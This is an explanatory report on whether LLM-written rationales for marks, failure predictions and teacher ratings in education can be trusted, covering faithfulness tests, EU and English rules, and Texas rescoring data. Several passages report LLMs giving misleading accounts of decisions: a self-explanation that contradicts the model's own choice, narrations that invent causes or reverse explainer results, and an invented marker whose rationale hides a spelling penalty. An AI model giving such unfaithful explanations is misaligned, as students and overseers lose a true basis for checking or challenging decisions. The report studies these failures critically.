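# Can generative AI be trusted to explain consequential decisions in education, and what validation does it need?

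## Which decisions are being explained, and what does generative AI contribute?

Schools, universities and exam bodies use software to help decide who passes, who gets extra support, which course a student takes and how well a teacher teaches. These decisions are consequential because they affect a person's grade, progress, admission, support or job. Such software is much older than chatbots. Automated essay scoring, for example, is already established in the GRE, a test for graduate-school applicants, and in TOEFL, a test of English, according to Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exams regulator Ofqual. Large language models (LLMs) are AI models that learn from huge amounts of text and generate ordinary language, so they can add a rationale, a written set of reasons, to a mark, a prediction or a recommendation.

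LLMs write the most readable reasons for marks, but they are also among the hardest marking systems to inspect. An expert can work out exactly how an older scoring engine combined measures such as vocabulary and length into a mark. According to Williamson's comparison of marking systems, nobody can do that for an LLM, which may also give the same essay a different mark the second time.

### The decisions

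Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, work through an invented example of a system that warns a physics teacher which students will fail the final exam. Of 1,000 students, 50 fail. The system flags 80 students, of whom 30 (37.5%) fail, and it misses the other 20 failures. Its accuracy is 93%, lower than the 95% that a system that never flagged anyone would score. If an LLM wrote a paragraph explaining each flag, 50 of the 80 paragraphs would be about students who passed.

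Some marks need more explanation than others. If a question accepts only the word "oxygen", the reason for the mark is obvious and no LLM is needed to explain it. For a 40-mark essay, as Williamson describes it, the marker picks the level description that fits best, then chooses a mark within that level, and two essays with quite different strengths can get the same mark. A student can therefore learn very little from the mark alone.

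Teachers are evaluated too. In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) trained and prompted models to rate lessons from transcripts. In their data, expert observers had rated 6,005 segments of elementary mathematics lessons, most of them 15 minutes long, from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback to pupils. About 81% of the ratings fall between 3 and 5. A teacher who gets a 3 would reasonably want to know which exchanges in the lesson kept the rating from being a 5.

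Course recommendations can be consequential even though the student makes the final choice. Kieser and colleagues describe a system that suggests courses based on a student's results, interests and career goals. If it steered a would-be engineer towards an easier mathematics course, the student could refuse, but would need to know the reason for the suggestion to refuse sensibly. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Trustworthy Intelligent Education*, that learners are typically minors and that such outputs can shape their educational paths.

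### Three jobs for an LLM

An LLM can put another model's output into words, explain a mark it assigned, or draft reasons for a decision a person has made. These explanations may look identical, but they are prone to different errors.

Suppose a conventional prediction model gives a student, Ben, a 62% risk of failing. A post-hoc explainer, such as SHAP, then estimates which inputs drove that output. It attributes 20 points to the baseline for the whole class, 25 to missed assignments, 12 to a low quiz score and 5 to everything else. The LLM turns this list into an explanation a tutor can read. If it writes that Ben "has lost motivation", it has invented a cause, because the prediction model had no data on motivation. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Plausible to Actionable* that LLM narration can distort a sound explanation by over-interpreting it, leaving causes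 out or making them up.

At least the numbers exist, so someone can check the prose against them. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) formalizes this check by requiring that the baseline, the cited contributions and the remainder add up to the stated estimate, and that every number in the prose trace back to that breakdown. Ben's figures add up, but the breakdown could still misrepresent the model. Even an accurate breakdown wouldn't show that missed assignments are the reason Ben is struggling, since he may be missing them because he is ill.

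An LLM's explanation of its own mark comes with no such list. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt these self-explanations partly because the LLM generates them by the same process as the answer, without separate access to its internal workings. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) includes an example from outside education of a self-explanation that didn't match the model's behaviour. Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which doing nothing killed four men and acting killed four women. The model chose to do nothing, on the stated principle of avoiding active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it contradicted that principle by choosing to swerve into the men.

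The same paper argues that self-explanations do help predict what a model will do. Only about 7% of the explanations from leading models were so misleading that every model using them to predict the behaviour got it wrong. But a teacher who sees a single rationale has no obvious way to tell whether it is one of the 7%.

Generative AI can also draft reasons for a decision it had no part in. For example, a teacher might give an essay 12 out of 20 and ask an LLM to write the comments. The LLM has the essay, the mark and perhaps the mark scheme, and it generates reasons that fit a 12. If the teacher had typed 15 by mistake, it might well have produced reasons for a 15. *Concept-based Rubrics Improve LLM Formative Assessment and Data Synthesis* (2025) found that some LLM explanations made sense under the rubric even where the LLM's score differed from the human's.

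The actual reasons for a mark are in the teacher's mind, and the teacher is aware of only some of them. Williamson notes that people cannot give complete and faithful accounts of how they reach decisions. The teacher may therefore agree with an LLM's explanation and approve it even though the reasons it gives played no part in the mark. If the teacher wrote down the real reasons before the LLM drafted anything, there would at least be something to compare the draft with.

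### Four ways to judge a rationale

A rationale is factually accurate if its statements about the student, the work and the rules are true. It is faithful if it identifies the factors that actually produced the decision. It is plausible if it seems convincing to a reader, whether or not it is true or faithful. It is educationally sound if its reasons are good ones for a teacher to give, meaning that they rest on the construct (the knowledge or skill the assessment is meant to measure) and help the student get better at it.

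The vocabulary is not settled. For instance, *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) uses "rubric faithfulness" to mean that a reader can trace each score to explicit criteria. This traceability is useful, but a score can be traceable to the criteria even when the model reached it some other way.

The four can differ widely, as an invented essay shows. Amira, who is sixteen, writes a mock-exam answer on why the Weimar Republic fell. The mark scheme offers 20 marks for explaining causes, supporting them with evidence and weighing them against each other. Spelling doesn't count. An LLM gives her 12, with this rationale: "The essay explains three relevant causes with accurate evidence, but does not weigh them against each other, so it falls short of the top level."

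Amira's teacher checks the rationale and finds it factually accurate, since Amira gives three causes with correct evidence but never compares them. It is plausible because it reads like something an examiner would write. It also looks educationally sound, since weighing causes is part of what the assessment is meant to measure and Amira now knows what to work on.

The teacher then runs the essay through the system 20 times, because a single run could be a fluke. The marks average about 12. When the teacher corrects the spelling and changes nothing else, the average rises to 15. When the teacher restores the misspellings and adds a good paragraph weighing the causes, the average is 12 again. The rationale was right that the essay lacked a comparison, but it was unfaithful to the decision because the missing comparison wasn't what held the mark down. Following its advice would improve Amira's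 essay without raising her mark.

The same mark could come with a different rationale. "Frequent spelling errors limit this response to 12" would be accurate and faithful but educationally unsound, because spelling isn't in the mark scheme. It would also be useful, since any history teacher would spot the fault at once. A rationale that praised Amira's unemployment figures, when she gave none, would be inaccurate, but a busy reader might find it just as convincing.

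The spelling effect is made up, and real systems need not have it. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested an LLM-based scoring system that held up well when researchers padded answers with meaningless text and generally gave lower scores when they duplicated text. The paper even suggests that AI scoring may be better than human raters at ignoring spelling. The teacher's experiment is not conclusive either. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that LLMs can react to changes as small as a missing comma, so a change in the mark after an edit needs careful interpretation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because nobody can observe the decision process directly and indirect tests can lead to different conclusions.

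Plausibility is much easier to measure than an explanation's other qualities, which may be why it is so often used in their place. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) compared written justifications for marks in pairs, using marking guidelines from New South Wales in Australia. The AI pipeline's justifications won more often than human ones, and their wording overlapped more with the syllabus and the official descriptions of each performance band. A justification that repeats the mark scheme's wording will tend to look good when read against it, and the comparison cannot show how the pipeline arrived at the mark. Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that technical terms may convince a layperson where an expert sees flawed reasoning, and the same presumably applies to a pupil and an examiner.

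### What makes a use high-stakes

The first thing to consider about a decision is how much is at stake. Kieser and colleagues classify automated feedback and adaptive learning platforms as low-stakes, and exam scoring, early warning systems and admissions as high-stakes. These categories are a bit coarse, because an early warning that prompts a friendly email has much lower stakes than one that keeps a student off a course.

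So it also matters how far the AI determines the outcome. Williamson reports a consensus that an automated system needs stronger supporting evidence when it is the sole marker than when it checks human marks. Williamson also cites a legal argument that the AI is still the decision-maker even if a person approves its output, when they do so without checking it.

Finally, it matters how easily someone can undo the decision. A poor comment on a draft lasts until the next draft, while a failed exam stands until the next sitting. In 1News' *AI exam-marking on the way for Year 10 writing tests* (2025), Grant Klinkum of the New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) argued that getting results earlier through faster marking would give students who failed more time to prepare for the next assessment a couple of months later. Some errors are hard to reverse because nobody sees them. The 20 failing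 students whom the invented early warning system missed got no flag and no explanation, so they had nothing to challenge.

### What is in use in 2026

New Zealand has used automated scoring in a high-stakes assessment, the national Literacy Writing standard. According to *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*, NZQA built the model in 2024, trialled it on assessments from September 2025 and used it for the standard in May 2026. People do substantial marking as a check, especially near the pass/fail boundary. Under the plan Klinkum described to 1News in 2025, human markers would check at least 20,000 items and their judgement would prevail in any disagreement.

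An email from Klinkum in NZQA's *AI Marking and Assessment OC02156 Redacted* put agreement between AI and human marking at about 80% in a pilot of some 35,000 responses. It gave rough equivalents for agreement between humans of 75% to 87%. The AI result is respectable, but it compares only marks and doesn't show whether a student who failed could get a true account of why. NZQA also plans to try AI marking on past papers from other exams, and promises in *Embracing AI in student assessments* to extend it only where it proves at least as good as people.

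England is more cautious. Ofqual's rules do not allow AI as the sole marker of regulated qualifications, though Williamson describes the regulator as particularly supportive of work on AI for quality assurance. AI marking is less restricted in mock exams. No More Marking, the company behind *Double Marker*, ran a pilot with 14 schools in June and July 2026 for GCSE English mocks, which are practice for the national exams taken at sixteen. It then filled 50 places for an autumn round.

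In its main service, No More Marking has human and AI judges compare essays two at a time and turns their choices into a scaled score. It recommends a set-up in which a teacher sees every response twice. Schools also get written feedback from both AI and people. Because each score depends on many comparisons with other essays, even an apt comment on one essay is unlikely to describe how its score was produced.

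Tushara (2026), in *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays*, reports that geography teachers in Singapore can now use Markly, the education ministry's marking tool, and that some secondary schools are piloting it in English, social studies and history. Teachers review, edit or reject its suggestions before students see them. Ghazali Abdul Wahab, who teaches English at one of the pilot schools, first marked three to five scripts in detail so that the tool could pick up his style. Within about two weeks, his students were on their sixth draft of one assignment. Markly can give grades, but Ghazali has chosen to grade the finished work himself, without AI. Its comments are therefore advice on drafts and do not explain the final grade. Students could easily think they do, because the comments imitate Ghazali's style.

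## What explanation is a student owed, and do human markers give one?

A student may want an explanation of a mark because she doubts that she deserved it, means to dispute it, or wants to do better next time. An explanation that is good for one of these purposes can be bad for another.

The rationale for Amira's history essay cited a missing comparison, but the mark was low because of her spelling. The rationale is respectable as a justification and decent as advice, but useless if she wants to challenge the mark. Her best argument is that the system wrongly penalised spelling, and nothing in the rationale would lead her to suspect this.

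Faithfulness matters most when a student disputes a mark. A justification can rest on reasons that nobody considered when the mark was given. To show that something went wrong, the student needs to know what actually influenced the decision or have the work marked again.

Instructors also use explanations to calibrate their grading, and institutions use them to check the quality of an assessment (Talsania, Shah and Dhage, 2026, *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*). An exam board that read 500 rationales like Amira's would conclude that its candidates were poor at weighing causes, and would not know that its marking system had a problem with spelling.

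### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that decide admissions, evaluate learning, place students at a level or monitor tests for cheating. These uses are listed because they may determine the course of a person's education and career, and can perpetuate discrimination if people design or use the systems badly, according to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*. Software that rates teachers is listed separately, under employment.

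In the Commission's examples, whether a tool is high-risk depends more on how its output is used than on what the output contains. A learning assistant that reports a student's strengths and weaknesses is high-risk if the teacher uses the reports when deciding grades, but a pronunciation tool that gives similar feedback only to the learner is not. A tool that suggests degree programmes to school pupils is also outside the list, because it only informs the pupil's own choice. That would exclude some course recommenders that might steer a would-be engineer towards easier mathematics. The examples don't mention early-warning flags like the one Ben received.

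The right to an explanation is in Article 86. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, a student can claim it if three conditions hold:

- The school, university or exam body took the decision on the basis of a high-risk system's output.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the student about as seriously.
- The student considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

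The institution must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The student doesn't have to ask the software company for them.

This right is useful, but it is much narrower than a right to know how a model computed a mark. Amira's school might write that an LLM proposed the 12, that a teacher confirmed it and that the main element was the lack of comparison. She could correctly object that spelling was a main element, but neither she nor the school would know she was right unless someone ran the kind of test her teacher ran.

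Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and data protection law provides part of it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because a teacher's involvement can take a mark outside these provisions. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide from agentliability-eu.pages.dev for organisations that use AI, points out that Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person is involved.

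The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the GDPR right quite generously. In 2025 it ruled on the case of a customer whom a phone company had turned down after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The words "actually applied" come close to requiring a faithful explanation. A 2017 case concerned human marking. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The court held that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data, which candidates can in principle ask to see. That gives a candidate whatever the examiner wrote down, which may be very little.

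### A right with nothing to attach to

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the duties for high-risk AI systems, but it did not simply postpone the right to an explanation along with them.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for education and the other listed uses, apart from one provision on guidelines. Those sections cover how a system is classified as high-risk, the requirements it must meet, and the duties of its suppliers and the institutions that use it. The amendment did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general starting date is still August 2026, so on paper students have had the Article 86 right since then.

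But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply yet. According to a working paper from the Council of the European Union on the proposal, no AI system counts as high-risk until Section 1 applies, although duties outside the postponed sections, such as Article 86, may already apply. Those two statements are hard to reconcile. If a student invoked Article 86 in December 2026, her university could reply that the right exists but that no system yet falls under it. The university would probably have the stronger argument, at least until a court ruled on the point.

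When the Act's rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027, they will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A private university that bought a marking tool in November 2027 and never had it redesigned could therefore stay outside the Act indefinitely.

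### England's rule about who decides

England's exams regulator, Ofqual, gives students a human decision-maker rather than a right to an explanation. Ofqual (2024) says it wrote to every awarding organisation in September 2023 to confirm that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. The rule covers organisations that issue about 11 million certificates a year.

Ofqual gave two kinds of reason against using AI as a sole marker. First, its rules require human judgement in marking decisions, which would exclude a sole AI marker even if its marks were excellent. Second, as a precaution, it was concerned that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how marks are decided could make the results unfair. Better evidence could address the second concern, but the first would remain unless the rules changed. Ofqual's definition of AI leaves out computer-based marking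 where human experts have clearly set the marking rules and the system can't go beyond them, so a program could still check whether a candidate wrote "oxygen".

This gives the candidate a mark that a trained person vouches for. Williamson describes markers as being trained to use the mark scheme and then applying their academic judgement to each response. Ofqual's conditions call for criteria that assessors understand and apply accurately and consistently. A marker can do all of this and still give the candidate only a numerical mark.

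### Academic judgement

In English universities, human judgement also protects the institution from some complaints. Students with unresolved complaints can go to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), but the Higher Education Act 2004 bars it from considering a complaint so far as it concerns academic judgement. A student can complain that the examiner lost two pages of her script, but not that her 58 should have been a 62.

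Jim Dickinson argues that AI marking could weaken this protection in *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), a comment piece on the higher-education policy site Wonkhe. He starts from the OIA's definition of academic judgement, which covers matters "where the opinion of an academic expert is essential". A judgement doesn't qualify merely because an academic made it, so the protection depends on an expert having looked at the work and formed a view. A student who can't challenge that view can still argue that nobody formed one, because who or what decided a mark is a question of fact, and the OIA can look into facts.

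Universities usually answer that an academic checks the AI's mark and signs it off. Dickinson doubts that this is enough, because the first number on the page tends to become the default, and cites an experiment in which teachers were less likely to correct an over-harsh mark if they thought an AI had given it. The university also saves money only if the academic doesn't redo all the thinking, and then it is hard to call the result academic judgement.

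The argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it yet. In the closest case Dickinson cites, from July 2025, an MBA student alleged that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation. The university denied it, and the OIA found it reasonable to give the marker's account more weight than the output of an AI-detection tool. A university that openly used AI to mark could not make the same denial. It could still say that its academics read each script and agreed with the proposed mark, much as a second marker may see the first marker's mark before agreeing with it. A student who won might gain only a fresh mark from a human, which might be no higher than the old one.

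A marker's rationale now matters more as evidence that they judged the essay themselves. Neat paragraphs of feedback used to suggest that someone had thought about the essay, but they suggest much less now that AI can write them. An academic's own rough notes, made before seeing the AI's mark, would be far better evidence that an expert had formed a view.

Some people think students are owed human marking regardless of its quality. According to Times Higher Education's *Resisting the temptations of AI may be impossible for underpaid markers*, the University of Leicester holds that an implicit teaching contract guarantees assessment by trained human experts. The article calls such commitments hypocritical because UK academics have been in dispute over pay and conditions for so long. An underpaid marker with a large pile of scripts may not give each one the attention the contract supposedly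 promises.

### What happened when Texas schools challenged marks

Texas has an unusually large set of data on what happens when people dispute marks. Since December 2023 the state has used an automated engine to score written answers in its STAAR tests, and people review about a quarter of the scores. The engine is not generative AI, as state officials have stressed, so the figures are not direct evidence about LLMs. They do show how a system for contesting marks works in practice.

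Texas schools made 2,758 requests for rescoring on the STAAR reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026, according to the Texas Tribune report *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026). People did all the rescoring. After the 2026 reviews, the state raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests.

The rescores don't show that a fifth of all marks were wrong, because people re-marked only the challenged scores. Districts had good reason to challenge the scores most likely to rise, since a district pays $50 for each test that comes back unchanged and nothing if the score changes. According to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, Texas also doesn't allow a rescore to lower a mark, so the process can't reveal scores that were too generous. Changes affected less than 0.5%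 of all the open-ended reading answers, but that isn't an error rate either, since nobody rechecked most of the other answers.

The computer had given 58% of the scores that later went up, and people had given 42%. If people give only about a quarter of all scores, they are over-represented among the corrections. They may get the harder answers, or districts may have challenged their marks more often. Nobody can tell which marker was more accurate without knowing how many of the 64,489 challenged scores came from each.

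Two people Menchaca interviewed disagree about why requests have risen so fast. Rachel White of the University of Texas at Austin thinks that educators who read their students' essays increasingly disagree with the scores. Allison Matney of the Texas Center for School Accountability thinks that superintendents have told one another that they can, and should, ask for a rescore. The success rate fits Matney's account a little better. The News-Journal put it at 28% in August 2025, with reviews still under way, compared with one in five for 2026. The rate would probably fall if districts had begun to send in weaker cases, though White could also be right.

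Matney notes that a couple of points may turn a fail into a pass, and so decide whether a student graduates. Yet the chance of getting a correction depends partly on the district, so two students with the same essay and the same wrong mark could end up with different results. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 reading tests for rescoring, and 34% came back higher. At $50 each, the unchanged ones would have cost the district about $170,000. North East, a district in San Antonio, looked at its students' scores and decided that rescoring requests wouldn't help its scores or its schools' ratings.

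The state objects to marking everything by hand because of the cost. A spokesperson told Menchaca that it would take four to five times as many scorers and an extra $15 million to $20 million a year.

A rescore corrects a mark without explaining it, which suggests that a student with a bad mark may be better off with a second marker than with a written explanation. The best protection is a check that doesn't depend on anyone complaining. In a separate exercise, content experts rechecked brief typed answers, none of them scored by the automated engine, to some questions in more than 1.6 million exams. Menchaca (2026) reported in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* that about 27,200 students gained credit, without having to persuade their district to file a request.

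### Is it a double standard?

If human markers can't explain their marks faithfully either, it may seem unfair to demand it of software. Zerilli and colleagues made this argument about algorithms in general in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). Applied to marking, it goes roughly like this:

1. Examiners can't observe the mental processes that lead them to a mark, so the reasons they give are often reconstructions.
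2. We accept those reasons anyway. When an examiner writes "no comparison of causes", nobody asks for a brain scan.
3. An AI system can give reasons of the same kind, in terms of what it took into account and what it was trying to assess.
4. We should hold people and AI to the same standard unless there is a relevant difference between them.
5. So it is a double standard to insist that an AI marker reveal its inner workings when ordinary reasons are enough from an examiner.

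Psychologists have long supported the first premise. Talsania and colleagues cite a 1977 review by Nisbett and Wilson, which found that people often can't accurately report what drove their judgements. An examiner irritated by poor handwriting may sincerely believe that the argument was weak.

In *AI, Explainability and Public Reason* (2021), the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure disputes the argument's second and fourth premises. Maclure argues that we accept an examiner's reasons because institutions make up for the limits of individual minds and can require decision-makers to defend their decisions to others, so we aren't simply taking the examiner's word for it. Adams replies similarly that shared norms make human judgement answerable. In marking, the institutions include training, senior examiners, second marking and appeals. The norms include a common understanding of what "weighs the causes"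 means, so a colleague can look at Amira's essay and say the examiner was wrong.

That seems right about human marking, but it doesn't rule out AI marking. An exam body can also have senior examiners oversee a machine and let students appeal its marks. Texas has people rescore the engine's marks, and in New Zealand people check AI marks near the pass/fail boundary. The reply does show that someone has to build these checks, since writing like an examiner doesn't make an AI as credible as one.

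The third premise is the weakest for LLMs. They can produce reasons in the right form, but an examiner's stated reason is also a kind of commitment. If she marks Amira down for not comparing causes and then gives full marks to a classmate who doesn't compare them either, a senior examiner can ask her to explain the inconsistency and correct her future marking. If an LLM gives the same essay different marks, its explanation of the difference is another piece of text whose faithfulness is just as uncertain.

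There are also practical reasons to ask more of an AI. An examiner with a prejudice against bad spelling may affect a few hundred scripts, while a model with the same fault could affect every candidate in the country. The model is also much easier to test, so an exam body has little excuse for not knowing whether its AI counts spelling. An LLM can mark Amira's essay repeatedly, with and without the misspellings, while an examiner would remember the essay by the second reading.

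### An audit of human explanations

Talsania and colleagues set out to give human explanations the scrutiny that researchers usually reserve for AI. In their data, ten expert tutors produced 400 gradings of narrative essays from a pool of 100 written by secondary-school students. For each grading, the tutor marked ten criteria, such as plot, characters and accuracy, for a total out of 40. The tutor also wrote comments and highlighted passages as evidence for particular criteria.

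The researchers then used these records to calculate a "reconstructed" score for each grading. For each criterion, they took the tutor's mark as a fraction of the maximum and averaged it over the highlighted passages, or used zero if there were none. They gave more weight to criteria where this average varied a lot between essays or fell to zero for lack of highlights. They added up the weighted averages and rescaled the total to 40.

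Next they deleted parts of the record to see how the reconstructed score changed. Deleting description, theme depth or characters lowered it by about 25% on average, while deleting the opening, the ending or the plot lowered it by less than 1%. They report that deleting highlighted passages had minimal impact. They suggest that the criteria are central to understanding a score, while the highlighted passages may mainly be justifications that tutors added afterwards.

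If true, that would be bad news for students, who naturally read a highlighted passage as a cause of their mark, but the result follows largely from the formula. If a tutor gives an essay 4 out of 6 for characters and highlights three passages, each passage is given the value 4/6, so their average is also 4/6. Deleting two of the passages leaves the average at 4/6. The reconstructed score for that criterion changes only when the last passage is deleted, and then it drops to zero. This would happen even if the tutor had based the whole mark on one of the first two passages deleted.

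The comparison between important and unimportant criteria has a similar problem. The researchers sorted the criteria into these groups by deleting each one and measuring how far the reconstructed score dropped. They then used the same deletions and the same measure to confirm that the groups differed, so a difference was to be expected.

More fundamentally, a reconstructed score is not the tutor's own thinking. The tutors' marks stayed fixed, and no tutor marked an essay with anything removed. Talsania and colleagues acknowledge this and say their experiments should not be read as showing the causal mechanisms of human judgement. The audit therefore doesn't settle whether human explanations are faithful, and the first premise of the double-standard argument still rests on the older psychological research.

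In the audit, the number of highlighted passages accounts for only 16% of the variation in total marks. This makes sense, because a tutor may highlight a passage to praise it or to criticise it. One tutor highlighted four passages about characters in an essay that got a third of the marks for that criterion, and a single passage on theme in another essay that got full marks. A student who counted highlights to work out what mattered would be badly misled.

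The tutors also differed from one another, falling into two groups. One group highlighted an average of 1.68 passages per essay for accuracy, and the other 0.68. Differences between tutors accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores, although that analysis covered only 183 gradings of 50 essays, judging by its degrees of freedom. A student could therefore get a different mark, and quite different reasons for it, from another equally expert tutor.

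Even so, a student who received one of these records would have much more to base a challenge on than most students who get only a mark. If she had 1 out of 4 for her ending and no highlighted passage to support that score, she could ask the tutor why, and another tutor could read the ending and disagree.

To test properly whether tutors' reasons are faithful, researchers would have to change the essays rather than the records. They could give one group of tutors the original essay and another group the same essay with the criticised passage repaired, then compare the average marks. If the averages hardly differed, the passage probably wasn't what had lowered the mark, even if the tutor who criticised it sincerely believed it was.

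## Can an LLM accurately explain another model's prediction about a student?

Putting another model's prediction into words is the easiest of the LLM's jobs to check, because anyone can compare the text with the explainer's table of numbers. Of the LLMs that researchers tested in 2026, the better ones followed the table quite closely, while smaller and cheaper ones often reversed what it showed. But good writing can't correct a table that misrepresents the model or a model that is wrong about the student.

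### How explainers produce the numbers

Ben's breakdown attributed 25 points of his 62% risk to missed assignments and 12 to a low quiz score. SHAP gets such numbers from the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to measure what each player contributes to a group. The formula for a feature *i*, as Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) give it in *ContextualSHAP*, is:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

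Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of features without *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the prediction from the features in *S* alone. The term in square brackets is the change in the prediction when feature *i* is added to *S*. The fraction weights each change so that the result is an average over every order in which the features could be added.

Suppose Ben's model used only the assignments and the quiz. It predicts a 20% risk with neither, 42% with only the assignments, 29% with only the quiz and 57% with both. The assignments add 22 points if they come first (from 20 to 42) and 28 if they come second (from 29 to 57), so their Shapley value is the average, 25. The quiz adds 9 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its value is 12. The two values add up to the 37 points between the baseline and Ben's prediction.

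Most models can't run with a feature left blank, so SHAP has to fill in the missing values. Interventional SHAP takes them from other students and ignores how the features are related. Observational SHAP takes them only from students who resemble Ben on the known features. Suppose the model doesn't use logins, but students who miss assignments also tend not to log in. Observational SHAP would give logins some of the credit, because Ben's few logins are a clue to his missed assignments. Interventional SHAP would give them none, which describes the model more accurately.

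LIME instead makes thousands of altered copies of Ben's record, runs them through the model, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to copies that are closer to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation, but they can mislead if the model's predictions for records like Ben's are too complicated for a weighted sum to capture.

Counterfactual methods look for changes that would reverse the prediction. The Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM) finds which features must be present or absent for the prediction to stay the same. Minimal Counterfactual LIME (MC-LIME) takes the features that LIME found important and changes them one at a time, then in pairs, then in larger groups, until the prediction flips. Ben might learn that the model would have predicted a pass if he had handed in two more assignments, which is easier to act on than a list of weights.

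### From clicks to advice

Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024) built a complete system of this kind, *iLLuMinaTE*, for three online university courses: digital signal processing, African cities, and geomatics (mapping and surveying). It works in five steps:

1. Software turns each student's clicks in the first five weeks into 45 measures of behaviour, such as the number of sessions, the share of videos watched and the regularity of study.
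2. A neural network uses these measures to predict whether the student will pass or fail.
3. LIME, CEM or MC-LIME estimates which measures mattered, and in which week.
4. An LLM receives those estimates, the student's own values and the syllabus, and writes a report that selects the causes worth mentioning.
5. The LLM shortens the report to at most 200 words of advice, in the tone of a comforting professor.

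The fourth step uses one of eight prompts, most of them based on theories of how people explain things to each other. The "abnormal conditions" prompt favours causes that are unusual, recent and under the student's control. That is a sensible way to choose advice, but it can leave out the factors that most influenced the model's prediction. For example, it would tend to leave out something the student did in week 1, even if that was the strongest factor.

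Swamy and colleagues generated 21,915 explanations with three 2024 LLMs, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 2 9B. They scored the explanations with yes-or-no questions, most of which GPT-4o answered after experts had annotated a sample. The explanations almost always used the pass/fail prediction correctly, with at least 98% "yes" answers for every prompt and explainer. They often used the course content much less well, with scores from 45% to 97%. Advice that ignores the syllabus is likely to be generic, such as "watch more videos".

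Two prompts scored very differently on whether the LLM's report rested on the explainer's results. With LIME, a basic prompt asking why the student was predicted to pass rather than fail (or the reverse) scored 0.45. A version that had the LLM rephrase the question and pick a relevant comparison scored 0.985. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that the rewording stopped the LLM from making things up.

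However, the two scores use different standards. According to the rubric in the paper's appendix, graders judged whether the basic prompt's reports were based "only" on the explainer's results, but whether the rephrased prompt's were based "largely" on them. GPT-4o also graded the basic prompt's reports more harshly than the human experts did, agreeing with them on 82% of answers, compared with 98% for the rephrased prompt. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap between the scores is real. The 0.985 is also less reassuring than it looks, because a report with four supported causes and one invented cause is still "largely" based on the data.

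The questions can also miss errors of interpretation. In one example, the three LLMs received the same data about a student whom the model predicted, with 99.74% confidence, would pass. The student's number of sessions in week 5 was 0.09 on a scale from 0 (the lowest in the course) to 1 (the highest). GPT-4o and Gemma called this low, and Llama called it high. In the advice to the student, GPT-4o described the low engagement as "concerning", while Llama praised the student for high engagement.

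It isn't clear that any of them was right, because the prompt included no class average, and a few extremely active students could have stretched the scale enough to put 0.09 above average. GPT-4o judged the 0.09 by comparing it with the feature's importance score of 1.0, which is like comparing a player's height with how much height matters in basketball. The prompt may have added confusion by describing CEM as a search for changes that turn a fail into a pass. For a student already predicted to pass, the changes would presumably turn a pass into a fail. Still, the reports all used the data and stated the prediction correctly, so they could do well on those questions.

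### Newer LLMs

Later tests are stricter because they check individual claims against the original numbers. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, trained a model on records from two Portuguese secondary schools and picked 100 students it flagged as likely to fail, who in their scenario have to take remedial classes. Five LLMs received the top three SHAP factors for each student and explained the decision. Another LLM extracted the claims from each explanation, and the researchers compared them with the original numbers. The table shows how often each LLM correctly stated a factor's value, its direction (for or against the student) and its rank in importance.

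| LLM | Value correct | Direction correct | Rank correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.9% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.5% | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| Mistral Large | 95.3% | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 93.5% | 72.1% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.0% | 71.0% | 57.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about 7 of 300 directions wrong, so between three and seven of its 100 explanations contained such an error. At least 29 of GPT-4o mini's 100 explanations did. A school that chose the cheaper model would get much less accurate explanations and couldn't tell from the writing.

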